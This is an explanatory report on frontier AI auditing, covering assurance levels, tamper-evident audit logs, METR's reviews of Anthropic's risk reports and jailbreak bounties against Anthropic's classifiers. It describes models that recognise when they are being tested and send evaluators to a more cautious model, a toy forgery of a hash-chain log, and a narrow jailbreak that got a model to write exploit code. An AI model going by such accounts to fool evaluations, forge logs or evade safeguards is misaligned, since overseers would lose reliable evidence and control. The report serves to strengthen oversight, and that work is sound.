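Recent events suggest that developers can tolerate these risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Under one, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six evaluators will spend four months at OpenAI with access limited to an agreed scope, and may publicly explain the limits of their work. In *OpenAI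 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits that both report "no serious problems" may deserve very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* to show this difference. An AAL-1 audit typically lasts a few weeks and relies on black-box access and the company's written statements. At AAL-2, auditors spend months with partial access to the model's internals, internal documents and staff from several departments. An AAL-3 audit lasts several years and gives auditors white-box access to every model and authority to examine anything. At AAL-4, several independent teams work as if the company is trying to deceive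 them. This level is meant for the highest stakes, such as checking an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

| Level | What auditors take on trust | What they can detect | What they cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Most of what the company tells them | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
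| AAL-2 | That the areas they sample are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving them | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; broken policies in the areas they examine | Problems elsewhere; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment and corner-cutting; material misstatements | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year |
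| AAL-4 | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in the cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates, and the two highest levels share a single figure. Brundage and his colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible in late 2027.

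If a developer claims that it ran no undeclared large training run, an auditor at AAL-1 receives a written statement saying so. She has little choice but to accept it, because she can't detect a different model on other machines by testing the released one.

At AAL-2, the auditor also sees records of how the company allocated its computing power, and can ask engineers about them. She might well find a run that someone carelessly left out of the public documents, but she is less likely to find one that the company hid. If the company lists 40 computing clusters and she examines ten at random, she has a 25% chance of picking the one where the run took place, and she will find the run there only if that cluster's records are honest. If the company leaves the cluster off the list, she has no chance of picking it. Brundage and colleagues therefore include undisclosed training runs among the things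 that an AAL-2 audit cannot detect.

An AAL-3 auditor would have continuous monitoring, detailed logs and compute accounting, which tracks how the company used its chips. She could use these to confirm that there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed size, unless the company had tampered with the monitoring or used chips that the accounting missed. At AAL-4, auditors could also use the chips themselves to help verify what had run on them, inspectors would arrive unannounced, and employees could earn a bounty for revealing unaccounted computing power. Even a fairly small run would then be hard to hide.

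Evaluators with employee-like access have gone somewhat beyond AAL-1, but they still cannot rule out a hidden run unless someone also accounts for the company's chips.

### How Volkswagen passed its tests

The two lower levels assume a more or less honest company. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example of how that assumption can fail. Brundage has used the phrase "Volkswagen problem" for the difficulty of making AI safety tests proof against deception, which he discussed on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

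American regulators approved a new car based on its emissions in a published laboratory test and the maker's own description of its emission controls. According to the facts Volkswagen admitted in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, its supervisors realised in about 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new American limits and sell well. Engineers instead wrote software that recognised the test. The car kept within the limit for nitrogen oxides during the test but sometimes emitted 35 times the limit on the road. When some engineers objected, a supervisor decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught.

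In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' Volkswagens. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They improved the deception by having the software check the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a laboratory test. Volkswagen added the new function to customers' cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

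In March 2014 Volkswagen employees learned that researchers at West Virginia University had measured emissions on the road. Two of the three cars they tested emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations until August 2015, when an employee disobeyed instructions and revealed that the cars behaved differently in the laboratory than on the road. By then the company had sold about 585,000 affected cars in the United States. It agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

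More paperwork from Volkswagen would not have helped the regulators, because the company was willing to lie in it. An expert with access to the engine software might have asked why it monitored the steering wheel. But the road test that exposed the emissions discrepancy was a black-box test, and it worked because the software did not detect that the car was being tested. It then took an insider to establish the cause, so the case supports both unpredictable outside tests and access to staff.

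An AI developer could cheat much as Volkswagen did, by recognising an evaluator's account and sending her questions to a more cautious model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments in which the developer cannot observe or influence the tests. An AI model may also learn to tell when someone is testing it even if nobody intended it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to cheat. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the reasons that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough.

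### Logs that show tampering

Volkswagen employees also destroyed documents when they expected an order to preserve them. An audit trail, a log of how a system was built and run, is a defence against this. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues suggested that such logs could cover everything from defining a problem to analysing accidents.

A log is much better evidence if nobody can alter it without being detected. The usual method is a **hash chain**. A hash function turns any record into a short code, called a digest, and each new digest depends on the new entry and the previous digest. A toy version starts with a digest of 1. For each entry, it multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. Suppose a company logs its chip use on three days, in thousands of hours, and later changes the second figure from 45 to 15.

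| Day | Original entry | Digest | Altered entry | New digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 19 | 12 | 19 |
| 2 | 45 | 78 | 15 | 48 |
| 3 | 30 | 76 | 30 | 66 |

The change on day 2 also alters the digest for day 3. An auditor who recalculates the digests will find that they no longer match the stored ones. In the toy version, a forger could disguise the change by also altering the third entry to 40, bringing the last digest back to 76. Real hash functions make such a match practically impossible to find. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working version for AI models, with a program that replays the chain and reports the first mismatch. An auditor can also use the log to list, for example, every approval to deploy a particular model.

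A company that controls the whole log can still alter it and keep it consistent by replacing the old digests with 48 and 66. As *BioFirewall* (2026) explains, the company could also delete the latest entries, because the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain. Someone outside the company therefore needs to hold the latest digest and the number of entries. One outsider may not be enough, since the company could show different versions of the log to different people. *NovaFabric* (2026) adopts a known remedy, in which several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it.

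A hash chain mainly prevents a company from changing its account after an auditor starts asking questions. It doesn't make the entries true, because it preserves false and accurate entries alike, and it can't reveal a training run that nobody logged.

### Why conclusions expire

Volkswagen's update changed cars that regulators had already approved. AI developers change their products far more often, usually for innocent reasons. They may retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions, relax a filter or give it a new tool, and any of these changes can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. A generous timetable doesn't solve this, because the developer may keep changing the model during the 20 business days that evaluators spend on it.

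Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions should expire or be downgraded when the facts behind them change. Each certificate would list the model's version, its safety settings, how customers access it, and the changes that would trigger a new review. Auditors would re-examine things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would prompt additional reviews, and software would monitor the product's behaviour continuously.

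Similarly, an aviation organisation must have its approval amended if its changes take it outside the requirements. For AI, nobody has agreed how big a change must be to void a certificate. Auditors could never keep up if every adjustment did, but if only a new model did, a developer could remove most of the safeguards from an old one and keep its certificate.

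## One risk report reviewed with and without inside access

In the autumn of 2026, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, one without inside access to the company and one with it. The report gives Anthropic's assessment of the dangers of its models as of 15 July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied on the report alone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on an investigation inside the company. METR published the results of that investigation on the same day, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

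| | Misalignment | Automated research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Date of review | 20 October | 5 November |
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The private version, other internal data, and staff in interviews |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | To veto the review or redact any part of it | To redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative for its assessment |

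### Reviewing the argument on paper

In the misalignment section, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on goals the company did not intend. The section mainly covers Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which, according to The Next Web, the company does not plan to release. Anthropic divides the argument into eight claims, much like a safety case. The seventh, "Threat modeling is sufficient", holds only if Anthropic has thought of every important way things could go wrong.

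A reviewer who has only the text can test whether the claims support the conclusion. The third claim, for example, is that a model is "very unlikely" to have a severe flaw that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic does not know about. Anthropic supports this with four weaker sub-claims. Two are that its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones each make such a flaw "unlikely". The other two are that its experiments with deliberately bad training and the nature of the training it actually used each make one "somewhat unlikely".

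Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. As an invented example, suppose a reader starts with even odds that the flaw exists, then divides the odds by four for each "unlikely" and by two for each "somewhat unlikely". The four reasons together bring the odds down to 1:64, a probability of about 1.5%. But if all four rest on the same tests, the reader should count only the strongest, leaving a probability of 20%. A reviewer can look for this kind of overlap without visiting the company.

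A reviewer without inside access can't tell from the report alone whether its evidence is accurate. Anthropic's fifth claim is that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from certain kinds of misalignment, and the report has a long appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of models. Reading an appendix would not have revealed the flaw that METR's employee found in that monitoring in March, especially if the people who wrote it did not know about the flaw either.

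Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and noted that METR had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced broader access for evaluators. They changed none of their conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback. The veto is still a reason for caution, because if Anthropic had used it, the public might never have known about the review.

Anthropic also included Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch reasoning errors with little effort, but it can hardly count as independent because Anthropic trained Claude.

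An earlier METR review shows how much an outsider can find wrong with an argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and also used some non-public material. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

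METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic was therefore probably right about the risk, but its report did not establish this. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and published two reviews, one of the original and one anticipating the changes. It recommended the first to readers, who might otherwise see only the revised report and not learn what was wrong with the original.

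### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The November assessment examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question that outsiders can barely study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models.

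This adds up to about half a year of one person's work, which is a lot for an outside evaluation but very little for understanding a company with thousands of employees. The access was unusually deep, though. METR calls it "unprecedented" and says it included forecasts of a future model's results, in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR stressed its uncertainty and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the judgement to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

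The main evidence METR could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR's possible explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

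It is hard to say how much of this METR could have worked out from public documents. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. He thinks the internal models make that argument untenable. But adding the latest of them raised the estimate only from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. Anthropic had also put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR published.

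A reader who believed those documents would already have known roughly what METR found. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the inside evidence probably changed their minds.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The clearest discrepancy METR found was between two versions of the same report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that the comparison is with how fast the work would go without AI.

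According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite and gave Anthropic's central estimate as just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 based on one leading indicator, and argued that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

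If Anthropic's central estimate was right, the public sentence was true. But it would also have been true if the speed-up had been only 1.2, and it left out the company's doubt about whether the speed-up was below two. Grossman's advice about the box of apples applies here. If a company that would prefer a low number says only that the number is below two, the safest guess is that it is just below two.

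METR's own headline figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's sentence, although both involve the number two. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its pace before October 2025, whatever the cause of the change, while Anthropic was describing the effect of AI alone. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and without it the pace would be 1.2. The effect of AI is then:

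2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

With the same 80% share, a pace of 1.3 would give an effect of about 1.2, and a pace of 3 would give about 2.1. These figures are probably slightly too low, because they are calculated as if AI gave no help in the earlier period. METR's estimate is also for October, while Anthropic was writing about July. The public figures therefore don't refute Anthropic's sentence, and the best evidence that the sentence gave the wrong impression was in the private report.

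An auditor can catch this kind of problem with both versions of the document and permission to discuss the differences, without spending eleven weeks inside a company. The longer investigation was useful instead for judging whether the private estimate was itself reasonable.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it disagreed with a step in the argument. It thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in November that Anthropic also seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since the February report, so a reader comparing the two reports has to check which threshold each one used.

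The speed-up figure matters more now because other evidence has become less useful. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models had saturated its best task-based tests, scoring too well for the tests to reveal much more. Outsiders can repeat a test on a released model, but they need the company's data to measure how quickly its research is going.

### What Anthropic removed

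On 14 October, METR set out its terms for this kind of work, under which it could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR used both rights in November. It wrote that it had been free to state its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

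Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In its policy on independent evaluators, Anthropic says more generally that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It therefore shows this information to evaluators and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

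This reason is credible, because a public account of what speeds up AI research would help Anthropic's competitors and could intensify a race between developers. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, so readers can't tell whether any particular cut was made for safety or out of self-interest. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow research down. This is a serious loss, because the size of the danger depends heavily on whether the acceleration continues.

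METR's terms cover whether the missing evidence was important, not whether Anthropic should have removed it. For the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic had asked METR and an internal team to comment on whether its redactions were appropriate. Readers of an audit would benefit from opinions on both questions, because only someone who has seen the redacted text can say whether a company cut too much.

The number of redactions is a poor guide to how open a company has been, because a reviewer who sees little confidential information has little to remove. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under a veto and had to remove nothing, while the team inside Anthropic had much better access and couldn't publish most of its best evidence. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where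 it noted otherwise.

Announcing the redactions also removes some of the doubt that lets a developer hide bad results by staying silent. Readers know from METR's statement that the evidence exists, that it mattered, and what METR concluded after seeing it. Legislators or another auditor can use METR's table to decide what to ask for.

### Relying on the auditor's judgement

A reader who can't see the evidence has to accept METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. How much this helps depends on how often each would report a low risk when the risk was high.

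Suppose a reader thinks the risk is equally likely to be low or high. A developer would call it low 90% of the time when it is low and 60% of the time when it is high. If the developer says the risk is low, the reader's confidence that it is low should rise from 50% to 60%. If the statement came instead from an auditor who says "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low but only 20% of the time when it is high, the reader's confidence should rise from 50% to about 82%. An auditor who copied the developer's errors would add no information to the developer's statement.

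METR's critics think it is closer to the developer than this example assumes. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, that it accepts tokens worth a lot of money, and that Anthropic can remove it at any time. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges replies that bank supervisors are backed by the power of the government.

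Gyges wrote in September, and the November reviews address part of the complaint. METR disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, criticised its wording and told the public how much evidence was missing. An auditor trying only to protect Anthropic would probably have done less. But these findings are not a strong test of METR's independence, because news of Anthropic's rapid progress also advertises its models. It would be harder to publish a report that the company had broken a safety promise or that its models were worse than it claimed.

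*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since given six METR evaluators access similar to an employee's and given up its veto over what they publish. The company can still make redactions, and no law requires it to continue their access.

Anthropic's policy says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can mislead, and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate. These requirements are reasonable, but the company being evaluated wrote them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up such evaluation.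 *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports widespread questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. This uncertainty makes the redactions matter more. Readers lose little by trusting an auditor's count of something, such as how many tests a company ran. But when an auditor interprets ambiguous data, another expert might reach a different conclusion, and the redactions prevent other experts from examining the data themselves.

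Showing the same material to a second evaluator, or to a government body that can keep it secret, would help without making it public. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would not require the company's consent. He is otherwise grateful to Anthropic for allowing the investigation, and would accept the redactions if there would be no report without them.

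### What one case can show

Anthropic's main conclusion about automated research held up when METR reviewed it with access to much of the company's internal data, which is better evidence than the company's word. The review also found that a sentence in the public report was less informative than the company's private estimate. Neither result is much help in judging the misalignment section, for which METR had no comparable access.

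The two reviews differ in subject as well as access, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of access. An estimate of how fast research is going may be easier to dispute than a claim that no hidden flaw exists. To measure the effect of access, an auditor could give the same section to two teams, one with the document alone and one inside the company, and have them write down their conclusions before they confer. METR reviewed the automated research section in both the February and August reports, with more access the second time, but by then the models, the argument and the threshold had all changed.

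Anthropic also chose to give METR inside access. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had a higher opinion of the company after reading the August report, provided "they are not silently omitting the worst of it". A developer that was omitting the worst would have the strongest reason to refuse an inside review, so the companies that volunteer for one may be more honest than the rest.

One case would be far too small a sample even if the company had been chosen at random. Suppose auditors could detect every serious false statement in a risk report, and they examined one randomly chosen report and found none. At 95% confidence, the share of reports containing such a statement could still be as high as 95%. After ten clean reports, it could be as high as 26%. It would take about 59 clean reports in a row to bring this upper limit down to 5%, and only a few companies write risk reports.

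## Bounties, outside testing and incident reports

METR could study Anthropic from the inside only because Anthropic agreed to it, but anyone who can use a released product can test its developer's claims about how it behaves. Software companies have long encouraged such testing with **bug bounties**, payments to outsiders who find and report security flaws. The 2020 report proposed that AI developers offer similar bounties for bias and safety problems.

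### From the 2020 proposal to Twitter's contest

Brundage and colleagues listed what a developer would have to settle before offering a bounty: how much to pay for flaws of different severity, how to collect and judge entries, when to make findings public, and how to handle fixes. They also warned that a badly specified bounty could create perverse incentives, because people will work on whatever it rewards. They thought it might make sense to pay for reports of flaws the developer couldn't yet fix, because users benefit from an accurate warning. They suggested that developers publish a model card together with an offer of rewards for finding problems the card leaves out.

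In 2021 Twitter held what it billed as the industry's first bounty for algorithmic bias. The contest covered a system that cropped photographs around whatever it predicted people would want to see first. It opened on 30 July and paid $7,000 in all, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). IAPP's *Twitter launches algorithmic bias detection challenge* reports five prizes, with $3,500 for the winner. Entrants showed that the system marginalised elderly and disabled people, according to The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021). 9to5Mac reports that the third-placed entry showed the system favoured Latin script over Arabic, and another showed it favoured emoji with lighter skin.

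Twitter risked little by holding the contest. Users had already noticed that the system favored white faces over Black ones. In an account republished by Machine Learning Times, Twitter says its own assessment had confirmed unequal treatment and that it had begun showing photographs uncropped in May. The contest found further kinds of bias for very little money, but it didn't test a claim that Twitter was still making.

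### Two tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has offered bounties on a higher-stakes claim, that its Constitutional Classifiers block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The classifiers are AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. A **jailbreak** is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is one that works on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them.

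*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 test open only to people Anthropic had invited. The company then opened testing to the public for a week in February 2025 and published the results in a post also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025).

| | By invitation, 2024 | Public, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 183 active, out of 405 invited | 339 |
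| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Largest prize on offer | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

In the invited test, an answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. One report seemed to succeed completely, but Sharma and colleagues traced this to an error in how they had connected the classifiers to the model. It was reasonable not to blame the classifiers, but customers depend on the whole product, including how its parts are connected.

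The most successful entrants mostly exploited weaknesses in the scoring, and Sharma and colleagues thought many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores indicated. Brundage and his co-authors had feared this kind of perverse incentive.

In the public test, nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The public and invited tests differed in more than who took part, so this result doesn't show that the public found what the invited experts had missed. The invited experts tested a 2024 prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too strict to sell. They could also usually resubmit only once, while an automatic grader gave participants in the public test immediate marks.

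Chance could also explain the difference. Suppose both systems were equally hard to break, and a universal jailbreak took 3,700 hours of collective effort on average. The probability that 4,720 hours would produce none is then:

e^(−4,720 ÷ 3,700) ≈ 0.28

So even if the prototype had been no stronger than its successor, the invited test had more than a one-in-four chance of finding nothing.

### What an empty result is worth

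A successful bounty entry refutes a claim that nobody can break a safeguard, whoever submits it and whatever their motives. If no entry succeeds, how much that supports the claim depends on the entrants' effort and skill and on which targets they were allowed to attack.

Effort is the easiest of these to quantify. If universal jailbreaks of the 2024 prototype had taken about 1,600 hours each on average, testers would have had a 5% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. The test therefore rules out an average below that at 95% confidence, but ten people working full-time could put in 1,600 hours in a month.

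Skill matters more than total hours suggest. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on later bounties for four versions of Anthropic's system. Entrants found four jailbreaks that worked on every question against the oldest version, and by their own account these took only 27 hours on average. Most of the hours in such a test presumably come from people who would never have succeeded.

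The prizes may not attract the best attackers. Anthropic's payments came to about $20 an hour in the invitation-only test and $15 in the public one. Some people enter for the challenge or the reputation, but a specialist who needed the money could probably earn more elsewhere.

Bounty hunters sent another of the four versions 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on every question. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's failure to find one therefore did not prove that none existed.

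Entrants found only one serious flaw in the newest of the four versions, in an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues call this their best result so far. But entrants had found five such flaws in the 569,000 queries to the earlier version. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7, so finding one is weak evidence of improvement over that version. The comparison with the oldest version is more useful, because entrants in the same kind of bounty had broken it repeatedly, which shows that they could find universal jailbreaks when these were fairly easy to find.

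The result also depends on what "universal" means. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on most of the questions, but they report finding none because no attack worked on all eight. The one serious flaw in the newest version worked on at least six. Simon Willison, a software developer, had already objected to this kind of goal in Anthropic's first test, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap.

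### A dispute over severity

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said that more than 1,000 hours of outside bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak (The Hacker News, 2026). Three days later, the US government restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

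Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

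The finding did not contradict Anthropic's claim about universal jailbreaks, because the technique was narrow. The two sides disagreed about how much a narrow one mattered, and the industry had no agreed way to decide. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
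- how many different tasks it works for;
- how easily someone could turn it into an attack;
- how easily an attacker could learn of it.

If a finding gives an attacker nothing that existing tools don't, it scores zero whatever the other answers are. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would probably score zero or close to it. The rule makes sense, since blocking one model achieves little if many others can do the same thing. But a developer scoring findings about its own product has an obvious interest in the result, so the scale would be more convincing if someone else applied it.

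### What developers pay for in 2026

The large developers' standing bounties do not cover many of the claims that their risk reports depend on. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, and in July OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty on biological risks into a permanent private one. Anthropic has a general bounty, whose terms it last revised in May, and the newer one for Fable 5.

| Bounty | What it covers | Jailbreaks | Access and secrecy |
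|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | Excluded | Public |
| OpenAI, biology | Questions about biological dangers | $50,000 for a universal one | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, general | Flaws in code and infrastructure | Excluded, but people may email them | Public; no disclosure until Anthropic confirms in writing |
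| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Help with cyberattacks | Included | Open to security researchers; Anthropic reviews submissions |

OpenAI's private bounty covers a far more important claim than its public one, but readers will learn less from it because participants have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. If OpenAI announces that nobody has won the $50,000, outsiders will struggle to find out how many people tried or how close they came.

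A bounty's scope can also be narrow. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, entrants could attack the model only in Codex Desktop, one of OpenAI's apps. An attack that worked only in ChatGPT would not have won, so if no one had won, that would have provided little evidence about ChatGPT's resistance to attack.

Anthropic tells participants in its general bounty that it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. But they may not even reveal that a flaw exists until the company confirms it in writing, and Anthropic sets itself no deadline for doing so. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020 that security researchers commonly give a company a fixed period to respond before going public. Such a deadline would make Anthropic's terms fairer to researchers and more useful to readers.

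### Testers whom nobody invited

People who test a model without an invitation may lose their account or face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Researchers who lose an account also lose access for their other work, so some avoid the most dangerous subjects or share findings only with friends. These observations come partly from the team's informal discussions with colleagues, so they don't show how common the problem is.

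They proposed two protections, which they called safe harbours. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical one, it would not suspend their accounts. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, companies could let universities or non-profits decide which researchers qualify, or give suspended researchers a transparent appeal. Letting universities or non-profits decide would also make it harder for a company to favour researchers it likes.

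In 2025, Longpre and many of the same researchers proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a centre to pass reports on to everyone affected. A technique that works on one company's model often works on others, so a bounty hunter who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed.

Developers have adopted parts of this. In its general bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules, but it decides at its "sole discretion" who has acted in good faith. It makes no promise there about suspending accounts. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, so it is unclear how far the promise protects someone who tests for them.

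HackerOne (2026), which runs bounties for Anthropic and many others, published a fuller safe harbour for AI research in January. Organisations that adopt it agree not to sue researchers, to exempt them from some terms of service, and to support them if a third party makes a claim against them. HackerOne's announcement did not name any AI developer that had adopted it. CyberScoop reports that the safe harbour builds on the US Department of Justice's 2022 decision to stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research. Research into, say, whether a model gives biased medical advice may not count as security research, so the department's policy may not cover it.

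### Red teaming as evidence

Red teams attack a system much as bounty hunters do, but usually at the developer's request. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to share their red-teaming methods and suggested forming a community of specialists from different organisations. They also warned that using the same approach across this community could create a false sense of security.

Outside red teams are now a regular part of major releases. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. That figure doesn't show how close the testers came to defeating them.

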